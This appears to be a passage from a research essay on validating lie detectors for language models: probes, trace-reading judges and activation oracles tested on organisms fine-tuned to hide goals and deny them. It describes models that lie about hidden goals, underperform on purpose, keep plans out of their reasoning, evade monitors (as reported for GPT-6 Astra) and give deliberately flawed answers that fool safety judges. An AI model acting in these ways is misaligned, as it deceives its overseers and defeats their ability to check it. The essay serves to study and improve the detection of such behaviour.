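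For the same two Qwen models, the median balanced accuracy of the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.81 on prompted lies to 0.65 on the organisms. The unrelated-questions classifier fell from 0.85 to 0.50, and the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell to 0.52. The judge scored 0.82.

Poor thresholds account for some of the decline in the probes' accuracy. The Did-You-Lie probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the organisms, compared with 0.87 on prompted lies. The unrelated-questions classifier's AUROC fell more, from 0.93 to 0.62.

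Cooney and colleagues also gave the system prompts about the user's gender to a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned, to see whether the problem came from the fine-tuning or the kind of lie. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still at or near chance, so they seem to detect this kind of lie poorly whether it comes from prompting or fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline on the trained versions.

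Cooney and colleagues warn that the judge's lead is partly an artefact of how they verified beliefs. They kept a lie only if the trace showed the belief, and then tested a judge that reads traces. This matches the middle row of the table above, which leaves out the silent lies. They don't know how many silent lies there were, so nobody can calculate from their results what the judge would have scored on all the lies.

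Their results for prompted lies suggest how much the judge depends on having a trace to read. It scored 0.95 or more on both Qwen models but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers. On Llama, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated-questions classifier both scored 0.84. Llama differs from Qwen in other ways, and writing no trace is different from writing one that leaves out the lie. Still, as in the worked example, the ranking reverses when there is no trace.

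The selection may also have helped the probes. A model's activations as it writes its answer can depend on everything it has already written, including its reasoning. Even a probe that reads only the visible reply may therefore pick up the effect of an earlier sentence such as "I should deny this". A low score on these organisms is fairly strong evidence against a probe, but a high score wouldn't show whether it could detect a lie when the reasoning contains no such admission. Hollinsworth and colleagues later tried larger probes on the same organisms.

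### Whether the trace reflects the computation

Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it accurately reports the computation that led to the answer. Labels don't require complete faithfulness. To label an episode a lie based on an admission in the trace, a researcher needs the admission to be right about what the model believes. Labelling an episode honest because the trace contains no admission requires much more, since the model would have to mention every belief that its answer contradicts.

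Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, reviews the evidence on faithfulness and argues that most of a model's reasoning takes place in its activations, with the trace as only a partial report. Some of the evidence comes from experiments that add a hint to a question and check whether the trace mentions it. Models trained to reason in writing mention influential hints more often than other models, but still omit many. If a model can follow a hint without mentioning it, a researcher can't conclude that the model concealed nothing just because its trace contains no admission. As with the starred options, though, the model may not have known that the hint mattered.

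Wang describes experiments in which, before a model had written out the relevant reasoning, its activations already contained information about whether its answer would be correct. Researchers could stop the reasoning early with little or no loss of accuracy. So a written plan to give a false answer may come after the model has in effect settled on that answer. This is a serious problem for using the trace to explain why the model lied, but a smaller one for using it as a label, because a person who decides to lie and only later puts the plan into words is still lying.

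In a third kind of experiment, researchers replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler text. On some tasks, the model kept much of the improvement that written reasoning normally brings, apparently because the extra text gives it more room to compute. A model could therefore benefit from writing a long trace that describes little of what it is doing. In such a case, even a detailed, innocent-looking trace would be poor grounds for an "honest" label.

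The evidence for trace labels is more favourable when a task can't be done without written reasoning. Wang cites work showing that traces are more useful for monitoring when the harmful behaviour requires complex step-by-step computation. For example, an agent that has to plan a fraud over many steps will probably leave evidence in its trace. Trace labels are likely to be least complete for short denials, such as answering "No" when asked about a hidden goal, because these need very little computation. Researchers most want labels for this sort of introspective falsehood.

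Wang presents the argument as a working hypothesis. Many of the experiments change both the reasoning text and the amount of computation, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. Wang treats results that rely only on probes as suggestive. Using those results to reject labels from traces would mean trusting probes whose accuracy also needs checking.

### When training affects the trace

Smith and colleagues also object that future models may not write about their deception. These models may be able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, or they may reason in a form that people can't read. A model that knew people were reading its trace might also have a motive to keep its plans out of it. If any of this happens, the rule will label more lies as honest, so researchers who look only at traces will find fewer lies.

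One likely cause is rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks, which developers try to avoid. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader also reads the reasoning and lowers the score when it reveals bad behaviour, the model may learn to leave the behaviour out of its reasoning but keep doing it.

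In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally given some of its graders access to the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses that report. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the traces of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes.

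OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had no substantial effect. Access to the reasoning had made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores. OpenAI's measure of *monitorability*, or how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning, had also stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on this measure.

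Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake would otherwise have caused. But it describes a scenario that the evidence doesn't rule out, in which the model mentions a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the grader penalizes it only in those, or about 15 in every million training episodes. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model might then learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same. Redwood Research puts the chance that training suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%.

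A change like this would hardly affect most labels taken from traces. As Redwood Research points out, the trace would probably still show when the model was planning a damaging action. But if the model falsely denied wanting power when asked, the trace would no longer contain the sentence that would have shown it was lying. An average score for monitorability is therefore weak support for labels that depend on rare admissions about goals.

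OpenAI also ran experiments on how much grading of this kind it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models had, and they did not produce the changes OpenAI looked for. Redwood Research finds this evidence convincing for the features of reasoning OpenAI tested, but suspects that grading could affect rare mentions of misaligned goals differently.

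Keeping graders away from the trace may not be enough to protect it. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's visible answers can also change its reasoning. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model may inherit reasoning that is already less informative. A model's traces might therefore be a poor source of labels even if its developer never graded them.

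### The decline in monitorability

In early 2026, there was good reason to think models couldn't easily keep things out of their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers from OpenAI and three universities gave more than 13 leading models instructions about their reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" while answering a genetics question. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%. A model that can't avoid a word when told to seems unlikely to be able to hide a plan, although these are different tasks.

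OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can control its reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

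These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. They show what the model can do, but are only indirect evidence of what it does without such instructions. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text. It also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

When labels come from admissions in the reasoning trace, a drop in the number of lies found could mean better behaviour or less informative reasoning. If a model tells 100 lies and admits to 60, the trace rule finds 60. If the rule finds only 30 for its successor, the successor may have improved, telling 50 lies and admitting to 30, or it may still tell 100 lies and admit to only 30.

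This may affect OpenAI's comparisons between the two models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of these flags may have come from the model's actions, which don't depend on what it writes in its reasoning. But if some came from the trace, part of the decline could be due to fewer admissions. OpenAI says the findings on monitorability underscore the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

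The design of future models could make the problem worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which can pass activations through the same layers several times to do more computation without writing anything. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the prospect that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

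OpenAI has already had to qualify one measurement for this reason. It tracks how often its models reason about how someone will grade, reward or monitor them, which it calls *metagaming*. In a post on the subject, OpenAI cautions that such reasoning "may not remain legibly verbalized" in the trace. Six days after releasing Astra, it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to emphasise that it measured only metagaming that a model puts into words. A dataset that takes its labels from reasoning traces needs the same qualification, because its positive cases are admitted lies and its "honest" cases are episodes in which nobody found an admission.

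## When the probe and the label disagree

When a probe contradicts a label, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement lowers the probe's test score even if the probe is right. Hollinsworth and colleagues encountered this problem with their model organisms. Their probes detected most organisms' lies about hidden goals but missed most of the responses labelled as lies from an organism trained to underperform at maths. The researchers suggested that this organism may not have been lying.

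### How the denials got their labels

The eight organisms were the Bird Labs model and seven that Cooney and colleagues had built. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each one whether it had a particular hidden goal, which was sometimes its own and sometimes another organism's. Before that, they had removed 153 of their 700 questions for being too general or for touching on more than one goal. For example, "Do you have any undisclosed triggers?" was too general because any of the organisms would be lying if it answered "no."

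They then gave a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the organism's hidden goal, the question, the reasoning trace and the answer. The judge decided whether the answer specifically denied that goal, whether it contained any other lie, and whether it displayed the hidden behaviour. The same model also acted as a trace monitor, without being given the goal, using the prompt and threshold from Cooney and colleagues' trace-reading judge.

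A denial of the organism's own goal counted as a lie only if the monitor flagged it, and a denial of another organism's goal counted as honest only if the monitor did not flag it and the judge found nothing false in it. The researchers dropped nearly everything else, so the training, the judge and the trace all supported the labels that remained. These sources are not independent, because the judge's input included the training goal and the trace, and training had taught the organism what to write in the trace. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that calling a denial a lie is an inference from how they or others trained the organism.

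The researchers gave the probe less information by removing the reasoning. They then added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the probe's score for the reply "No" from its score for "Yes". They also ran two other detectors, an activation oracle and *self-report*, on the same denials. Self-report measures how much more likely the organism is to answer "No" than "Yes" to that question.

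The table lists each detector's AUROC. The last column is for a later experiment in which the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

| What the organism does | Probe | Self-report | Oracle | Probe, after an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Steers users toward animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
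| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Treats the user as male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Treats the user as female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five organisms. Self-report did about as well overall, with a median of 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.908. On the two gender organisms, self-report and the oracle were almost perfect while the probe was much weaker, so the labels are probably right and the probe is missing something. Hollinsworth and colleagues question the labels for the maths organism, but not for these two.

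### Did the maths organism know it was underperforming?

With the threshold set to allow at most 2% false positives, the probe caught 13 of the maths organism's 282 lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer two explanations. The probe may miss lies because this organism tends to write "I am trained to" do something in its reasoning, where others write "I do" or "I know". Or the label may be wrong, because the organism might not believe it has the goal when the conversation doesn't involve maths.

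They support the second explanation with two findings. First, the oracle also did worse on this organism than on any other, catching 18 of the 282 lies. Second, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when they gave the organism a maths question and left its answer in the conversation before asking about the goal. On this account, the organism's own wrong answer made it believe it underperforms, so its denial became a lie.

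This is plausible, but the example changes more than the organism's belief. The probe was trained on conversations in which the text contradicts what the model says. A wrong maths answer makes the denial more like those conversations, so the probe should do better even if the organism's belief stays the same. The example raised the AUROC for every organism, including those whose beliefs nobody had questioned.

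The lies and the honest denials also followed different kinds of exchange. Each lie came after a maths answer that a judge had identified as showing the hidden behaviour. Each honest denial came after a question from another organism's area, such as AI safety, which the maths organism had no reason to answer falsely. The probe may therefore have been responding to the earlier falsehood. Researchers could check this by letting the organism get a maths question wrong and then asking whether it invents citations. If its honest "no" also scored high, the wrong answer would be enough to explain the result.

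The trace filter raises a more serious problem. All 282 lies passed it, so the monitor had found strong evidence of lying in each conversation. But if the maths organism can write that it is trained to underperform without believing it, the other organisms may not believe their admissions either.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran the probe with the reasoning left in the conversation and without the follow-up question. The average AUROC was 0.95 for the two gender organisms but only 0.70 for the maths organism. The maths result weakens the reply that the organism holds the belief while its reasoning is in the conversation and loses it when researchers remove the reasoning. An explicit admission in the reasoning nearly meets their first condition for belief, clear evidence in the context, yet the probe still did poorly. The Did-You-Lie probe that Cooney and colleagues trained on different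 data scored about 0.74 on this type of organism, averaged over versions built on two models.

A rough calculation also suggests that bad labels are not the whole explanation. Suppose that a share *q* of the 282 "lies" are sincere, and that a detector can't distinguish them from the honest denials. They contribute an AUROC of 0.5, so

measured AUROC = 0.5q + A(1 − q),

where *A* is the detector's AUROC on real lies. If each detector's *A* equals its median across the eight organisms, the probe's result implies that 68% of the supposed lies were sincere. The oracle's result implies 32%, and self-report's implies 46%. All three detectors scored the same denials, so there can be only one true share. The medians are crude stand-ins for *A*, and the oracle may have benefited from the fact that the lies and the honest denials answered questions on different subjects. Still, the probe probably missed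 some lies that the oracle ranked correctly. Some of the denials may be sincere, but the evidence is not good enough to relabel them all.

### A denial that depends on the customer

Hollinsworth and colleagues have a better case for trusting the probe over a label with the Bird Labs model. This model is supposed to have its hidden goal with enterprise-tier customers but not free-tier ones, and the system prompts for the two tiers differ by only one line. With an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a false-positive rate of at most 2%, with an AUROC of 0.997. With a free-tier customer, it flagged only 2% of the same kind of denial at the same threshold, and its AUROC was 0.745. The judge, which had no information about the customer's tier, had classified these free-tier denials as lies.

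There is good evidence, independent of the probe, against the judge's label. On held-out questions about graphics processors, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to free-tier customers. A password that makes the model reveal its goal worked 99 times out of 100 in the enterprise tier and once in 100 in the free tier. Flagging the denials in both tiers would have counted against the probe.

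The word "enterprise" doesn't explain the result by itself, because the model's honest denials of other goals scored low with the same line in the prompt. But an AUROC of 0.745 is well above chance. If the free-tier denials are simply honest, the probe should not usually score them above other honest denials. The model may retain some trace of the goal in the free tier, or questions about cloud providers may score higher for an unrelated reason. Running the original Qwen model on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

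If the probe is right, an auditor who talks to this model only as a free-tier customer will get a correct reading but no warning about how the model treats enterprise customers.

### Telling a correction from an excuse

If researchers relabelled the maths organism's denials as sincere, this could be seen either as correcting a bad label that the probe had helped them find or as changing the label to improve the probe's score. The revised score would be the same in both cases, so readers have to look at how the researchers decided to change the label.

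It helps if the researchers fixed the labelling rule beforehand. They did so for the Bird Labs model, designing its two tiers to produce different labels. The maths organism's denials met the rule for lies, and the doubt about its beliefs arose as an explanation for the probe's low score. Hollinsworth and colleagues do report the 63% in their main results and leave the labels unchanged. A stricter procedure would specify what an organism must do to count as holding its goal, and would exclude any organism that fell short before running the probe.

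Researchers should examine the labels that a probe agrees with as closely as the ones it disagrees with. Suppose 100 of 1,000 binary labels are wrong and a worthless probe classifies each case at random. It will disagree with about 500 labels, of which about 50 are wrong. If a reviewer who gets 80% of cases right re-examines only those 500, they will correct about 40 of the wrong labels but also overturn about 90 of the 450 correct ones. All 130 changes bring a label into line with the probe, so the probe's measured accuracy rises from 50% to 63%. If the reviewer had re-examined all 1,000 labels, its expected accuracy would have stayed at 50%.

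Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the oracle and the experiment with an example on all eight organisms, so readers can make some of these comparisons themselves. At a false-positive rate of at most 2%, the oracle and self-report each caught 6% of the maths organism's lies. For the organism that flatters Anthropic researchers, the oracle caught 13% and self-report caught 7%. If the oracle's failure is a reason to doubt that the maths organism believes it has its goal, it is also some reason to doubt the same of the flatterer. The probe did fairly well on the flatterer, so this doubt was not raised about it.

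Finally, a good revision should predict something new. The idea that the maths organism lacked the relevant belief did predict that an example would raise the probe's score, but the score would also rise if the probe works better when the evidence is in the conversation. A better experiment would be to ask the organism to divide a set of tasks, including maths problems in English and Spanish, between itself and another model. An organism that doesn't believe it underperforms in English should treat the two languages alike. If it handed over the English problems and kept the Spanish ones, its denial was probably a lie that the probe missed.

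### Can an activation oracle settle the matter?

An oracle answers in ordinary language, which makes it look like a way to ask the activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to inspect. They put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question. At each placeholder, they take the oracle's own activation vector *h* and add an activation vector *v* from the inspected model, rescaled to the same length:

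h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The oracle then answers the question without seeing the text that produced *v*.

Training an oracle takes about a million examples, many of which need labels. Some are questions about what a system prompt told the model to do. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In a third kind, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the activations, and any text supplies the answers. The correct answer comes from text in all three cases, so anyone who asks an oracle whether a model is lying about a hidden goal is relying on it to generalise from questions that a reader of the text could have answered.

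An oracle sometimes does generalise beyond its training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs without any activations from fine-tuned models, then applied it to models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce two common faults in activation oracles, vague answers and invented details. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's reasoning trace in two and write a question about the second part, which the oracle had to answer from the activations of the first. These questions improved the oracle's overall score more than any other single change. But the training answers come from the trace, so if a model leaves its deception out of its traces, the answers will leave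 it out too. An oracle trained this way is therefore a poor independent check on labels that also come from traces. Bauer and colleagues also warn that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case it adds little to what a person would learn by reading the text.

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested how much to trust a particular answer from an oracle. They used the secret-word task, where the training determines the correct answer, with four oracles, 20 secret words and 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and method. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%. When asked to state their confidence as a number, the oracles gave numbers that separated right answers from wrong ones little or no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53. One oracle wrote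 "100" almost every time.

Other ways of measuring confidence worked better, but the best ones required information about the answer. When Torrielli and colleagues scored each of the 20 candidate words instead of letting the oracle write freely, accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%, and the AUROC of the confidence score was at least 0.92. Without a list of candidates, they could sample 20 answers and use the share that agreed as the confidence score, but they needed five labelled secret words to tune this method. They also used known answers to choose a layer for three of the oracles. For Qwen 3.6 27B, accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through.

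An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates and no labelled examples. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest case and the most important one for auditing. Agreement between the oracle's samples still ranks right answers above wrong ones better than chance, so it can help the auditor decide what to investigate first. But even high agreement can't rule out a mistake that the oracle makes every time. In a similar secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items were left.

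The oracle that Hollinsworth and colleagues used had an easier task, choosing only between "yes" and "no" when asked whether the assistant had responded truthfully. Even so, on five of the eight organisms, its scores for lies generally fell on the truthful side of the halfway mark. The AUROCs were still good because lies tended to score higher than honest denials. But to turn those scores into verdicts, a researcher would have to use labelled denials to choose a different threshold, and for the maths organism those labels are in dispute.

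### What changing the activations can show

Researchers can also push a model's activations along a probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes, a test that Herrmann and Levinstein call "use". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment showing that the result may be weak evidence of how well the direction works as a probe.

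They studied whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Like lying, this is hard to label because the model may recognise a test without writing about it. They used a section sign (§) as the label, training Qwen 3.5 27B to put it in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested and to leave such thoughts out of its reasoning.

One of the directions they tried was the average difference between activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that announce ordinary use. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the organism normally used the sign in 5.0% of its answers. Pushing its activations toward "evaluation" raised this to 40.8%, and pushing them the other way reduced it to 0.2%. But as a probe, the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.485 across four other test sets, about the same as guessing. The difference in test sets doesn't explain this, because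 the same thing happened on EvalAwareBench, one of the four. There, pushing toward "evaluation" raised the rate from 11.7% to 56.4% and pushing the other way reduced it to 0.2%, yet the AUROC was 0.494.

Donnelly and colleagues pushed along the direction at six layers, while the probe read it at a single layer just before the model began to reason. An artificial push may also be much larger than the differences that normally occur along that direction, so it can change the output even if something else usually determines the output.

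None of the other methods tested predicted the sign reliably either, but the sign may be a poor label in some of these tests. On a test set called Triggers, every method was close to chance. There, 27% of the original Qwen model's traces mentioned a suspicion that the request was meant as a test, while 4.8% of the trained organism's answers used the sign. Across all the prompts, the sign tended to appear where the original model had recognised an exam-style question (rank correlation 0.42), but not where it had suspected the intent behind a request (−0.09). A probe that detected this suspicion would therefore disagree with the sign, but the probe might be correct.

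An experiment on the maths organism would have a similar weakness. Researchers could push its activations toward "lying" or "honest" and count how often it admits to underperforming. A change in that rate would show that the direction affects admissions, but a direction that made the organism more agreeable could have the same effect. The researchers would also still be judging its belief from what it said.

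### How thermometers came to overrule touch

People have built accurate instruments from poor standards before. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang examines how scientists tested thermometers without circularly assuming that thermometers were accurate. People first relied on touch, and could trust an early instrument because its liquid rose in things that felt hot and fell in things that felt cold. Once they trusted it, they could use it to correct touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives one reading for the lukewarm water, and we trust that reading over touch.

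Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. As The HPS Podcast summarises it, we begin from an imperfect position and use what we find to correct it. We have reasons to correct touch besides its disagreement with the thermometer. Touch contradicts itself about the lukewarm water, so we can doubt it without relying on any instrument. The explanation that each hand has adapted to its previous bath also leads to a new prediction, that the sensations will swap if the hands swap baths first.

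Thermometers also disagreed. Lecture notes from NYU reproduce Chang's figures for mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that all read 0 at one fixed point and 100 at another. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, one would already have to know the temperature. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement*, and researchers face the same kind of circularity when they validate a probe.

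In the 1840s the physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress with a test that assumed only that a thing has one temperature at a time. He checked whether thermometers of the same type gave the same reading when he varied how he built them. Air thermometers agreed more closely than other types. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that this was not a final proof, since Regnault could always have varied something else. Scientists had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

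Probe researchers can run similar checks. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried four probe designs on the maths organism, and all four had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.64. But all four were trained on FIBS, so a fault in that dataset could affect every one of them. A test closer to Regnault's would train probes on different data and compare how they classify each denial, since two probes can have the same AUROC and miss different lies.

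Thermometry had several advantages that this research lacks. One was that anyone could roughly check a thermometer by touch for most everyday objects. Nobody has even a rough way to check whether a model is telling the truth when it denies having hidden goals.

Scientists also had fixed points such as the boiling point of water. They had to make sure these points really were fixed, but they could do this by boiling water repeatedly under different conditions, according to NYU's notes on *Inventing Temperature*. In 1693, before scientists agreed on fixed points, Edmond Halley complained that makers graduated their thermometers by "Standards kept by each particular Workman". Probes for hidden goals are in a similar state. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe for each organism, and the same score means different things on different probes. Instructed lies about simple facts are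 the nearest thing these probes have to a fixed point.

Extending a probe from those to lies about hidden goals is more like measuring the temperature of a furnace too hot for ordinary thermometers. The potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated such temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, but according to a passage by Chang in the NYU notes, each was as poorly established as his, and "their main strength was in their agreement with each other."

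Finally, temperature stayed the same kind of thing while people learned to measure it. About 150 years passed between Halley's complaint and Regnault's experiments, and people could still check an early result about boiling water at the end of that period. By contrast, a language model's beliefs may change with one line of its system prompt, and its developer may replace the model within months. Researchers who use a probe to correct a label must then check whether the correction and the probe still apply to the next model.

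## When agreement between signals is evidence

Regnault trusted air thermometers because they gave the same readings however he built them. Researchers could similarly use agreement between transcripts, reasoning traces and activations as evidence that a model lied. No single signal can settle the question, but each can fail for different reasons. A transcript judge may mistake a joke for a lie, a trace reader will miss a lie that the model never wrote about, and a probe may have learned the wrong feature. If these failures are unrelated, all three signals will rarely flag the same honest episode, so agreement among them is good evidence of a lie.

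In a 1981 essay, the philosopher of science William Wimsatt called a thing robust if several independent methods can detect it, and used robustness to tell real things from artefacts of a single method. He also warned that methods can seem independent when they aren't. For example, several mathematical models in biology implied that natural selection between groups of organisms has little effect. When Michael Wade reviewed them, he found that they shared simplifying assumptions that made such selection look weak.

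Automated judges can share a bias too. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) told language models to answer harmful requests with instructions that looked dangerous but contained deliberate flaws. In one answer, the model QwQ-32B explained how to make two chemicals that don't exist. Eight judges scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and QwQ-32B's average score ranged from 0.78 to 0.998 across the judges. Some of the answers may have been dangerous after all, but if most were as flawed as intended, the judges agreed because they all scored the same text and failed to detect that the instructions wouldn't work.

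### Agreement about the wrong property

Signals can also agree because they all respond to something other than lying. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that a measure should agree with other methods of measuring the same trait (*convergent validity*) but not agree too closely with measures of different traits (*discriminant validity*). To check both, they recommended measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations.

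Suppose teachers and classmates both rate some children for honesty and courtesy. If the classmates' honesty ratings correlate more strongly with their own courtesy ratings than with the teachers' honesty ratings, the classmates may just be reporting whom they like.

Fiction, sarcasm and honest error can all produce false statements, so a lie detector may mistake them for lying. To check whether signals confuse lying with role-play, a researcher could use a transcript judge, a trace reader and a pair of probes to label each episode twice, once for lying and once for role-play. The three signals' lying labels should agree with each other more closely than any one signal's lying labels agree with its own role-play labels. If they don't, the agreement about lying may be agreement about role-play.

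Gupta and colleagues recommend a simpler version of this check, testing a deception probe on text that is false but not deceptive, such as hallucinations and sarcasm. They also recommend listing two to five rival explanations in advance and matching deceptive and honest cases on topic, length, tone and style. The two probes that flagged nearly all their sarcastic replies would fail this check even if every other detector gave the same results on lies.

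A transcript judge often can't tell an honest mistake from a lie, so the trace and activations have to be used to distinguish them. When the judge, the trace reader and the probe all flag a false statement, their agreement is weak evidence of a lie unless the trace reader and the probe both usually leave honest mistakes unflagged.

### What three flags are worth

Bayes' theorem gives the strength of the convergence argument. The odds of a lie are the probability that the episode is a lie divided by the probability that it is honest. A signal's *likelihood ratio* is how often it flags lies divided by how often it flags honest episodes. When all three signals flag an episode,

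posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃.

Multiplying the ratios is valid if the signals are *conditionally independent*, meaning that their errors are unrelated among honest episodes and among lies. For example, among honest episodes, a false flag from one signal should not make a false flag from another more likely. The signals will still tend to agree across all episodes, because they all respond to lies.

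Suppose 1% of episodes are lies, and three signals with independent errors each catch 80% of lies and falsely flag 10% of honest episodes. Of 100,000 episodes, 1,000 are lies. Each signal flags 800 of the lies and 9,900 of the 99,000 honest episodes, so an episode that a given signal flags has a 7.5% chance of being a lie. All three together flag 512 of the lies and 99 of the honest episodes, so an episode flagged by all three has an 84% chance of being a lie.

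Now suppose that 5% of the honest episodes are role-plays and that a role-play always triggers all three signals. Each signal keeps its overall false-flag rate of 10%, so it falsely flags about 5.3% of the other honest episodes. Each signal looks as accurate as before when tested separately. But all three now flag the 4,950 role-plays and about 14 other honest episodes, along with the same 512 lies. The chance that an episode with three flags is a lie falls from 84% to about 9%.

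The table gives the chance of a lie for several patterns of verdicts.

| Verdicts | Independent errors | Shared role-play cue |
|---|---|---|
| One signal, which flags | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Two signals, both flag | 39% | 11% |
| Three signals, all flag | 84% | 9% |
| Three signals, two flag and one clears | 13% | 34% |

With the shared cue, a third flag slightly lowers the chance of a lie, because a role-play always triggers the third signal and a lie triggers it only 80% of the time. An episode flagged by the first two signals but not the third is far more likely to be a lie than one flagged by all three, because the missing flag rules out a role-play.

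Assuming that no lies occur in role-plays, three flags would mean a 97% chance of a lie if researchers could identify and exclude the role-plays. The shared cue weakens the evidence from agreement so much only because nobody has accounted for it.

A balanced test set makes the problem hard to see. If half the episodes are lies, an episode flagged by all three signals has a 99.8% probability of being a lie when the signals' errors are independent, and 91% when they share a cue. Both look good, but a single flag already gives 89%, so with the shared cue the other two signals add little.

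Signals can share misses as well as false flags. If each of the three signals misses 20% of the 1,000 lies and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same 8 lies. If 100 of the lies leave no sign in any signal, and each signal still misses 20% overall, all three will miss about 101. Lies that a model tells by reflex might leave no sign if the model neither writes down a plan to lie nor represents internally that it is lying. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study of seven kinds of lie in which every detector failed most on lies that could not be identified from the transcript alone. That is a reason to expect shared misses on those lies, though detectors can do badly on the same kind of lie and still miss different examples of it.

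Researchers can measure shared false flags directly if they have many episodes they know are honest. If they test *n* such episodes and none gets all three flags, the true rate of three false flags could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. With 100 honest episodes, the rate could be as high as 3%, and the chance of a lie after three flags could then be as low as 15%. Establishing the 0.1% rate behind the 84% figure would take about 3,000 honest episodes. Methods that estimate error rates from agreement alone don't need known cases, but they require assumptions about how the errors are related.

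### When one signal borrows from another

A probe can learn the systematic mistakes in its training labels, so its agreement with the judge that supplied those labels is partly a result of its training. Donnelly and colleagues used ten probes to study whether a model recognises a test, and six of them learned from reasoning traces that a judge had labelled for signs of recognition. Agreement between one of these six probes and a judge that reads the traces would be weak evidence that either was right.

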